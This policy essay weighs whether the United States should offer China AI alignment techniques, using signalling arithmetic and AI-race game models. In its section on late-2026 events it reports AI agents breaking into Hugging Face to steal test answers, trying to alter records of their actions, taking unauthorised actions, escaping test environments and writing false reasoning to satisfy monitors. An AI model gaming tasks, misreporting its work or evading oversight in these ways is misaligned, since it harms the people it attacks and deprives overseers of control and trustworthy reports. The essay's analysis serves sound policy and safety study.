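On 29 September, four days after the White House announced its AI dialogue with China, President Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* also reports a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. Voters who want safer AI at home may still object to helping China with its models.

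In November, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) did not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do", as Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*. Less than two weeks later, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused Microsoft of arming a company that works closely with the Party (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He was responding to news that Microsoft was negotiating to sell cloud services to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and to give it access to OpenAI's models. Sharing a safety tool would be easier to defend than this commercial sale, but an opponent could also accuse a state of arming its rival by sharing a test for hacking ability.

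Individual scientists have their own reasons to be careful. The Cox Report of 1999, in which a US House committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets, helped end a series of visits between US and Chinese weapons laboratories. Chinese technology companies have been cautious too, and in July 2026 they refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026).

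Opposition at home makes an offer more convincing only if it deters hostile governments more than benign ones. In the earlier example, a benign government would make an offer with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.2, so an offer raised Beijing's belief that the government was benign from 0.3 to about 0.63. If fear of Congress halved both probabilities, an offer would still raise that belief to about 0.63.

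If no offer came, Beijing's belief that the other government is benign should now fall only to about 0.22, instead of 0.10, because many benign governments would be too nervous to make one.

An administration hostile to China might well find opposition to the offer harder to face, because its supporters are more likely to want China to fail. But it could also tell those supporters in private that the offer was a trick. Beijing would have to judge whether the administration was more likely to be facing that opposition or to have privately reassured its supporters.

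### Which research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most powerful AI systems everywhere, help the rival's programme more than one's own, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They then considered how far each risk applies to four areas of research:

| Area | Possible gain in capability | What it might expose | How a rival could abuse it |
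|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it | Small if it only confirms what both sides already know | Chip designs and data-centre security | Hidden flaws that allow cheating |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Minimal where they record shared knowledge | Little, outside national-security topics | Steering standards to suit its own companies |
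| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Larger, because general tools also help other AI work | Details of national computing systems | Misusing the computers or planting backdoors |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Larger if they include ways to draw out a model's full abilities | Depends on the subject, with hacking among the most sensitive | Tampering with models or test systems during joint exercises |

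They judged verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, but they did not advise governments to avoid cooperating on the other two. They based this ranking on reasoning about each area rather than on measurements, and they deliberately left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. A state that followed the ranking could therefore end up sharing something harmless that hardly anybody needs.

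Differences within an area can matter more than how the areas rank. Among evaluations, for example, a method for testing whether a model gives biased answers reveals little of military value, while a method for testing whether it can attack a power grid may reveal a lot. The Bucknall paper also suggests that rivals could jointly evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI models without the same risks as evaluating the models directly.

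RAND was more cautious and thought it might be safer to avoid technical subjects altogether. It preferred topics such as risk management and incident reporting, on which the United States could also learn from China. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

In November 2026, Bessent suggested that the two countries exchange best practices for testing models. He could have meant written procedures, which would make the exchange one of the safest kinds of cooperation, or the tests themselves, which would make it one of the more difficult.

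### Weighing safety against capability

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, proposes a more flexible test that compares how much safety a technique adds with how much capability it adds. He accepts that the line between testing for a capability and building it can be fine. But if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, he suggests that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

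The percentages are illustrative, since there is no agreed scale for either quantity. Even with perfect measurements, a government would have to decide how much it values Chinese safety and how much Chinese capability harms it. Benign and hostile governments would weigh these differently, and this is where the test conflicts with the wish to send a signal.

Suppose that making Chinese models 25 per cent safer is worth 10 to any American government, because fewer accidents would spread across the border. Suppose also that each 1 per cent of extra Chinese capability costs a benign government 2 and a hostile one 4, because a stronger China would be harder to dominate. The United States could share one of three techniques, each of which adds the same amount of safety:

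| Gain in Chinese capability | Net result for a benign government | Net result for a hostile government | Who would share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +6 | +2 | Both |
| 4% | +2 | −6 | Only the benign one |
| 6% | −2 | −14 | Neither |

By Sheehan's test, the technique that adds 2 per cent is the best one to share, but both kinds of government would share it, so Beijing would learn nothing about American intentions. Sharing the 4 per cent technique would show benign intent. In this example, sharing a technique reveals which kind of government is offering it only if the technique adds between 2.5 and 5 per cent to Chinese capability.

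A benign government gives up 4 by sharing the 4 per cent technique instead of the 2 per cent one, so it would do so only if being believed were worth more than 4 to it. A hostile government would give up 8 by making the same switch. If being trusted were worth more than 8 to it, it would switch too, and the rival would again learn nothing from the offer.

An official who chose the 4 per cent technique would also have to justify it. Moolenaar's committee would presumably ask why the United States had passed over an equally good safety tool for one that helped China more. The official could truthfully answer that China would find the offer more convincing because it hurt the United States more, but that is unlikely to satisfy a committee worried about China catching up.

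The example depends on hostile governments minding Chinese capability more than benign ones do. A benign government frightened of China might mind just as much. In that case, sharing a technique would not distinguish a benign government from a hostile one, however much the United States gave up by sharing it.

Sheehan avoids this difficulty because he does not rely on the exchange to prove goodwill. He calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" for now. He hopes instead that technical discussions will give each side confidence that the other understands the risks. An exchange can do that even if the offering state gives up nothing, because specialists can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a problem.

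### If alignment methods give no lasting advantage

All this assumes that the United States loses something when China learns an alignment technique. Many people reply that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, so secrecy gains little. The data Bucknall and colleagues used give this argument some support. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

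The American lead may also be shrinking. In January 2025 RAND thought the United States "quite clearly" led China in technical safety research. Eighteen months later Sheehan wrote that the lead was "far from guaranteed" and that the next breakthrough might come from China.

RAND conceded that secrecy might only delay Chinese discoveries, but argued that even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress became much faster. The length of the lead also limits how much good sharing can do. If China would find a containment method by itself in two months, the United States would prevent only two months' worth of accidents by sharing it.

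Suppose sharing the method benefits the United States by 3 a month, through avoided accidents, for as long as China would otherwise have been without it. Losing the lead harms a benign government by 1 a month and a hostile one by 5. A benign government then gains 2 a month by sharing, and a hostile one loses 2. A hostile government would lose 4 in total by sharing a method on which China is two months behind, and 36 if China is 18 months behind. If it expected to gain 10 from being trusted, it would share the two-month method and keep the 18-month one. Only an offer of the 18-month method would therefore give Beijing much evidence about American intentions. Sharing the two-month method would still leave a benign United States 4 better off, whatever Beijing thought of it.

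The reply is strongest for techniques that only make models safer, because learning them early gives a rival no advantage, and weakest for training methods that also make models more useful to customers or soldiers.

An administration trying to get an offer past Congress would have a strong reason to argue that China was about to discover the technique anyway. Officials in Beijing would hear that argument too, and if they believed it, they would conclude that the United States had given up almost nothing.

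## How an offer can look like fear of one's own systems

Beijing would judge an American offer of alignment techniques partly by how much Washington was giving up. It would also see the offer as evidence about American AI, because Washington would be unlikely to consider sharing a tool for catching deceptive models unless American engineers had found such models or expected to.

Chinese officials have few other ways to find out. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in September 2026 that American developers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks*, 2026).

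### Four conclusions a rival might draw

Beijing might conclude that American systems misbehave, that they are close to a dangerous threshold, that safety problems are slowing American developers down, or that the Americans have solved a problem and can afford to share the answer. A solved problem suggests strength, and the other three suggest trouble. The details of the offer would help Beijing choose between them:

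| Possible conclusion | Details that favour it | Details that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's systems misbehave | A tool for one specific fault, offered soon after an incident | A general method, offered on a schedule set long before |
| The sender is close to a dangerous threshold | Tests for abilities that no public model has yet | Tests only for abilities that models have had for years |
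| Safety problems are slowing the sender down | A request for joint research, or for both sides to slow down | New American models appearing as often as before |
| The sender has solved a problem | A finished tool, with results the rival can reproduce | American laboratories not using the tool themselves |

Engineers often learn to fix a fault by running into it, so if OpenAI offered a working containment tool, that would suggest both that its models had escaped and that the company now knew how to stop them.

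Reaching a dangerous threshold can also be read as a sign of strength. AI companies define levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). A Chinese official could take that as a warning that the model is hard to contain, or as news that the United States had a formidable new weapon. Anthropic's Mythos had already caused worry of the second kind. The Next Web cited an assessment in which Mythos wrote working attack code on its first attempt more than 83 per cent of the time, and described Mythos as the AI system that China fears most.

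An offer is evidence of what the sender believes about its own systems, and the sender may be wrong. A government might offer help because its engineers have overestimated a danger, or offer nothing out of complacency while its models are deceiving it.

### How much an offer adds to what is already known

Suppose the United States would offer alignment techniques with probability 0.6 if its AI were in trouble and 0.3 if it were not. If Beijing puts the chance of trouble at 0.5, then it should expect 45 offers in 100 cases, 30 of them from a United States whose AI is in trouble. An offer should therefore raise Beijing's estimate from 0.5 to about 0.67.

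If Beijing already puts the chance of trouble at 0.9, the corresponding numbers are 54 troubled senders and 3 untroubled ones, so its estimate rises only to about 0.95. The offer is equally strong evidence in both cases because it doubles the estimated odds of trouble, but going from 9:1 to 18:1 makes little difference to anybody's plans.

When a rival already believes a government is in trouble, the government therefore reveals little by making an offer, and it would not gain much by keeping quiet. With these probabilities, the absence of an offer would lower Beijing's estimate from 0.9 to about 0.84.

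What Washington offers can matter more than whether it offers anything. Suppose the 0.6 for a troubled sender consists of a 0.45 chance of proposing joint research on an unsolved problem and a 0.15 chance of handing over a finished tool. For an untroubled sender, suppose the chances are 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to the same 0.3 as before. Beijing's estimate of trouble would then change as follows:

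| Estimate before the offer | After an offer of joint research | After an offer of a finished tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Offering a finished tool makes Beijing slightly less likely to suspect that the United States is having trouble with its own AI systems, even though offers in general are twice as likely to come from a country having such trouble. American officials who worry about looking frightened could start by offering methods that already work, but both countries most need help with the unsolved problems.

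### How public the fear was by late 2026

By December 2026, Beijing already had reason to think American developers were worried about their own systems, even without an offer. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves disclosed break-ins by their models. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) explained that OpenAI's models had been working on hard cybersecurity problems and had concluded that stealing the answers was the best way to score well. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said it was an open secret among developers that they had long expected such an incident and still didn't know how to prevent one.

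METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that at least a fifth of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the episode had been interested in altering the records of what they had done, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. None of them alerted a human. The British government's AI Security Institute separately documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

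On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading American laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support international efforts to pace the automation of AI research. A copy of the signatory list, saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so Beijing could not dismiss the statement as the work of a few unhappy junior employees.

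Anthropic argued in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were still concerned about the methods used to assess the risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk should grow as the models improve.

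Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its assessment could fail. For example, the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or might notice more often that they are being tested. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

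*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the most alarming account, appeared on 24 November and cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

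All this is much better evidence of misbehaviour than of delay. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to improve safety. But they largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI held back Astra in August, and by 1 September it was promising a broad release soon. A Chinese analyst could reasonably be nearly certain that American models misbehave and still doubt that this has delayed the United States much.

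The analyst should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Suppose Beijing began with even odds of serious trouble, and that the July incidents, the staff statement, METR's finding about the early-warning threshold and Mills's report would each double the odds on its own. If the four were independent, the odds would reach 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, but if the last three only repeated what the July incidents had shown, the odds would be 2 to 1, or 0.67.

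The truth is probably somewhere in between. About three-quarters of the people who had signed the statement by 28 July worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies Mills's sources were describing. METR's finding relied on unpublished data from Anthropic. But in July, the models Mills described either did not exist or had been seen by few people.

### What an official offer could still reveal

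An offer from Washington would suggest to Beijing that American officials believed the engineers' warnings. A staff petition could not show this, because engineers can be frightened without convincing their government.

Their public record on this was mixed. In the summer of 2026 the White House raised a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then kept the models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). The government took the danger more seriously than the developer did, but the danger was that people would misuse the models for hacking, and officials can worry about that without expecting AI to escape human control. On 8 September, after the escapes, Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. He could have said that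 whether or not he privately feared a loss of control.

Suppose Beijing sees only a 0.4 chance that the American government believes the warnings about loss of control. Suppose also that a government that believed them would offer alignment techniques with probability 0.6, and one that did not would do so with probability 0.2. An offer would then raise Beijing's estimate from 0.4 to about 0.67, even though the same offer barely changed its opinion of American laboratories.

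An offer is good evidence that a government fears its own systems only if governments without that fear seldom make such offers. An administration that wanted a success to announce at a summit might make one whatever it thought of the danger. If the probability that an unafraid government would make the offer were 0.4 instead of 0.2, Beijing's estimate that the offering government is afraid would rise only to 0.5.

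An official offer might also hint at evidence that the public has not seen. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and other unpublished data for the November review, and American officials test the strongest models before release. If people with that access thought a particular tool was urgent, Beijing could infer that the unpublished results were at least as worrying as the published ones. But officials may not know everything the companies know. Toner pointed out that no policy then in force would have required OpenAI to tell even the government about the July attack.

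The choice of tool would also be informative. Mills relied on anonymous sources for the claim that models write false accounts of their reasoning. If Washington offered Beijing a method for detecting such accounts, Chinese specialists would have good reason to believe the claim and to look for the same behaviour in their own models.

### Candour as influence and as ammunition

Toner thinks American officials should want China to draw such conclusions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes her as arguing that Americans could influence China a great deal by being honest about what they see in their own models and how they are responding. She called the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center proposed that the United States open its September talks with a technical briefing on the attack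 and let the Chinese side ask questions.

The argument has some force because a report of a failure is easier to believe than a warning. A company about to go public has little obvious reason to invent a story in which its own models attack another firm. Specialists can also check the report for consistency, compare it with the victim's account, and try to reproduce the behaviour, which they can't do with a speech about shared risks. Toner's proposal includes the American response as well as the failure, so a Chinese laboratory could copy that response.

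This was partly tested on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report on the attack and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their independent investigation. Both reports came out in Chinese as well as English. ChinaTalk followed the response in China. Three days later *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a prominent account that drew heavily on the two reports. The newspaper used strong but neutral language and asked how to detect such behaviour in time. In another of its articles, Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, recommended treating every AI agent as a potential insider threat, with restricted privileges and automatic cut-offs. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, had already drawn similar lessons in July. He thought the main point was that an agent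 never gets tired, so it can fail ten thousand times and still break in.

State-led accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model". Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to examine its records of the attack because the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the material. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had saved the day, although it seems to have helped mostly with the investigation after the attack. ChinaTalk cautions that Beijing did not necessarily order this coverage, since Chinese media know that nationalism sells.

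Opponents of candour can also point to deliberate influence campaigns. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. An official American admission would be useful to such operations, and more quotable than a company's technical report.

A more practical objection is that candour about failures can show a rival where to attack. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, one of the former US officials who valued talks for the insight they give into China, even spoke of learning "how to exploit" its vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could attend an American briefing for the same reason. A full description of how the agents escaped their test environment would help engineers close the gap, but it would also help anyone who wanted to exploit it. The briefers could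 leave out steps that still worked against American systems, but the Chinese specialists would then have less to check.

The propaganda objection weakened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI published a Chinese translation of an account of its own failure. After that, a government briefing could add only a little to the embarrassment. The objection about vulnerabilities remains, because the details worth hiding are still unpublished.

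The evidence for Toner's side has limits too. Chinese specialists took the reports seriously, but they already worked on security, and the information came from companies rather than the US government. The new AI Safety Governance Framework that China published in September warns about AI that might exceed human control, but it is weak evidence that candour changed anyone's mind, because such a document probably takes more than a few weeks to draft. Kyle Chan has argued that China will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it takes meaningful action, as it did with climate policy a decade ago.

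### Whether Chinese experts see an American problem

Openness about American failures will do less to change Chinese practice if Chinese readers think only American AI gets out of control. Some currently think this, for quite different reasons.

Xu's reason is that American developers are ahead. He suggested that they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot yet, and that the Chinese may need to speed up until they feel it too. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also says that progress is faster at American laboratories, so people there "may see more dangerous things" (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). On this view, loss of control is an American problem only for now, and an American offer gives Chinese laboratories useful advance notice of what they will face.

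Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, blames American ideology instead. On 30 August it published a long attack on Anthropic that also set out conditions for talks with Washington. The article described an "American disease", in which a company mistakes its own safety standards for the world's. A reader who accepts this view would see an American offer of alignment techniques as another example of the disease, and would not find the techniques any more relevant if Chinese models caught up with American ones.

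The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders see the greatest risk in an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, they have a reason to listen to a briefing even if they fully trust their own companies. They would want to know whether the Americans could contain their models, because a failure could also harm China.

Chinese engineers and regulators are already working on the problem. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a recent paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, co-written by its chief executive, which warned that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Reuters reported in September that China was drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, and described the general Chinese view of advanced AI as powerful but manageable. Qian has argued that many in the West don't realise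 how far China has progressed in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. American officials who listened only for the phrase "loss of control" could therefore underestimate how much their counterparts already worry about it.

For the same reason, an offer from Beijing might be more informative than one from Washington. No Chinese laboratory has had a public scandal on the scale of the July attack or a comparable petition from its staff. If American officials put the chance of serious trouble in Chinese laboratories at 0.5, a Chinese offer would raise their estimate to 0.67 on the earlier assumptions. An American offer would raise Beijing's estimate for American laboratories only from 0.9 to about 0.95.

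American officials have one source of information that their Chinese counterparts lack. In IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), a Chinese report based on Huawei's own record of the September session, Xu called Chinese progress relatively transparent because most Chinese models are open source. Americans can download those models and test them for the fault that a Chinese tool is meant to catch. A Chinese offer would reveal the most about models that Chinese companies have not released, because Americans cannot test them this way.

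## Whether the offer slows the rival or speeds it up

If Beijing concludes from an offer that American engineers fear their own models, it might slow down, or it might start racing, putting speed of development ahead of safety to get or keep a lead. The technique itself can also change how fast China develops AI, whatever Beijing thinks of the people who sent it.

### When haste pays

A state that wants to win a technology race but fears a disaster does better by hurrying when:

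extra chance of winning × value of winning > extra risk of disaster × cost of disaster

Suppose China is behind the United States. Careful development gives it a 0.2 chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 0.05 chance of a disaster, which would be a loss of 200. Haste raises the chance of winning to 0.4 and the chance of disaster to 0.25. The expected value of care is 0.2 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 10, and the expected value of haste is 0.4 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = −10, so a well-informed China is careful.

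Beijing has to estimate all these quantities, and an offer can change its estimates. In a mathematical model of the race from RAND, the decision to accelerate is likewise a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

China might think that safety problems are holding the Americans back. If it now expects to win a prize worth 100 with probability 0.3 by being careful and 0.8 by hurrying, hurrying adds 50 to its expected winnings, and it races. But if it thinks its chances have risen to 0.4 and 0.6, hurrying still adds only 20, so it has no more reason to race than before. News of American trouble speeds China up only if it increases the gain from hurrying. If the Americans have stalled so badly that China will probably pass them anyway, China can be careful and still expect to win.

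The offer might also suggest that a breakthrough is near. With the original chances, China would race if it came to value winning at more than 200. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If that is right, an American offer to share tests for abilities no public model has could draw Beijing into a race it had not yet joined.

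China would also slow down if it came to see rushing as riskier or came to trust American intentions. With that trust, losing to the United States would look less terrible, so winning would matter less.

An offer can change Beijing's mind in any of these ways even if no Chinese laboratory uses the technique. The technique itself has an effect only if developers use it, and that effect would be the same if they had found it in a journal. Using it makes rushing less dangerous, and may also make rushing more likely to succeed if the technique makes models more capable.

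### A technique that makes haste pay

Suppose Washington gives China a technique that cuts the risk of an accident by 60 per cent, to 0.02 if China is careful and 0.10 if it hurries. Being careful is now worth 20 − 4 = 16 to China and hurrying is worth 40 − 20 = 20, so China hurries, and the risk it runs doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. China is still better off than it was before the offer. The United States faces a faster competitor and, if an accident in China could also harm Americans, a greater danger.

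This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when a precaution makes each one smaller. Some Americans similarly worried that nuclear locks might let Soviet forces keep their weapons on higher alert.

The technique would do harm only if it cut both risks by between 50 and 80 per cent. With a smaller cut, China would stay careful and become safer. With a larger one, China would hurry but still run a lower risk than the original 0.05. Officials could not easily tell where a real technique falls because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

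The effect also depends on the kind of technique. A monitor that developers can switch on without slowing their work might reduce only the risk of haste. If it cut that risk to 0.10 and left the risk of care at 0.05, haste would be worth 20 and care 10. A testing method that takes months would help only developers who were willing to wait. If it cut the risk of care to 0.02, care would be worth 16 and haste would still be worth −10. It would be easier to persuade Chinese companies to use the monitor, but the monitor would also be more likely to make them hurry.

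So far we have assumed that China knows the true risks. Suppose instead that it believes the risk from haste is 0.10, when it is really 0.25. It then expects a payoff of 20 from haste and 10 from care, so it races. If an American offer convinces it of the true figure, it becomes careful and the risk falls to 0.05.

An offer can include a warning, a technique or both. With the technique that cuts both risks by 60 per cent, and a warning that Beijing believes, China would actually run these risks:

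| China's estimate of the risk of haste | No offer | Warning only | Technique only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (too low) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Sharing the technique lowers the risk if China is already racing but raises it if China is already careful. Sharing only the warning leads to the lowest risk in both cases. But Beijing has reason to doubt a warning from a competitor that would gain if China slowed down, and a working tool is one of the few things that could back the warning up.

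### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found risk compensation in a race that lasts many rounds. In its model, two states compete to be first to deploy a powerful technology. Each has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. In each round, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it reaches level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

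The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and the danger disappears, so states have a reason to wait. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing something in between. The paper uses "enmity" for how bad losing is, since a state minds losing more when it dislikes or fears the winner.

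In one numerical example the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. The states' behaviour depends on the risk of disaster each time one of them deploys its most powerful version:

- Above about 20 per cent, both can wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits but the leader deploys the weaker version. If they draw level, both deploy the most powerful one.
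- Below about 17 per cent, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage.

A technique that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would lead both states to abandon the caution that had kept them safer. Once they deploy the most powerful versions of their AI at every stage, any further cut in risk makes the race safer.

Bitter rivals start cutting corners sooner because they will accept more danger to avoid losing. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when hostility is high. Sharing would then do the most good with a rival that is already cutting corners, the kind Congress would least like to help.

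Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as an example. Major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead while much of the danger remained. They advise researchers that it may sometimes be better to share results only when they would reduce the risk substantially, or to work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

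In the model, techniques that help China catch up can either reduce or increase the danger. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, the laggard gambles on deploying early. Catching up then makes it more careful, because it can get the same performance more safely, so a gain in Chinese capability could reduce the danger. If there is less enmity or the laggard is weaker, it waits while it is behind, and the danger grows as it catches up.

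Some of the model's assumptions fit an offer badly. Both states know every risk exactly, so neither can learn from a warning. A safety improvement reaches both at once, whereas a state that offers a technique normally has it already. Where several patterns of behaviour are possible, the calculations use the least dangerous one, so the real danger might be greater.

### Faster safety research and limits on speed

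A different kind of help could encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can either race or keep level with safety research.

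The firms race if the risk is low enough, so a technique that reduces the risk can start a race here too. Faster safety research has the opposite effect, because a firm gives up little by staying safe when the safe speed is close to the top speed. With one set of profit values and a disaster rate of 0.3 whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the firms cannot sustain pacing if safety research moves at half of full speed. If it moves at nine-tenths of full speed, they can sustain pacing but not all-out racing.

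This suggests that offering a rival a tool differs from offering to help its safety researchers work faster. The tool makes today's models less dangerous, while training, research methods and shared test results might increase how fast China could safely develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but in their model nobody chooses the speed of safety research, and both firms always benefit equally from it.

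Even a lot of extra safety work may barely reduce the incentive to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories as AI progresses from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing top human experts. When the laboratories race, this takes 18 months, and the scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory devoted 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance would fall to 53.6 per cent. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable, the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent and the period would lengthen to 69 months.

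The figures are illustrative and the starting probability is an assumption, but the reason for the gap between 53.6 and 4.1 per cent applies more generally. Extra safety work does not reduce what a laboratory gains by getting ahead of the others. Gan makes the same point about the voluntary commitments that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which include safety audits but no limit on speed.

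A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. The same would presumably be true of a government convinced by a warning. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states which understand the dangers of superintelligence are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. If so, an offer that persuaded Beijing of the danger would lead it to hold back only if it also expected American restraint.

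*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, begins with a simple model in which two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. A warning can help only if it changes the payoffs by making both states fear a disaster more than they want to win. The sender could also offer its knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that such a bargain can sometimes enforce itself.

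### What an offer reveals about who is ahead

An offer also gives Beijing information about how advanced American AI is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such information can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, another team's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

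The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Neither capability known | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it. When they know both teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at the gap between them divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead takes a 40 per cent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead takes an 80 per cent risk.

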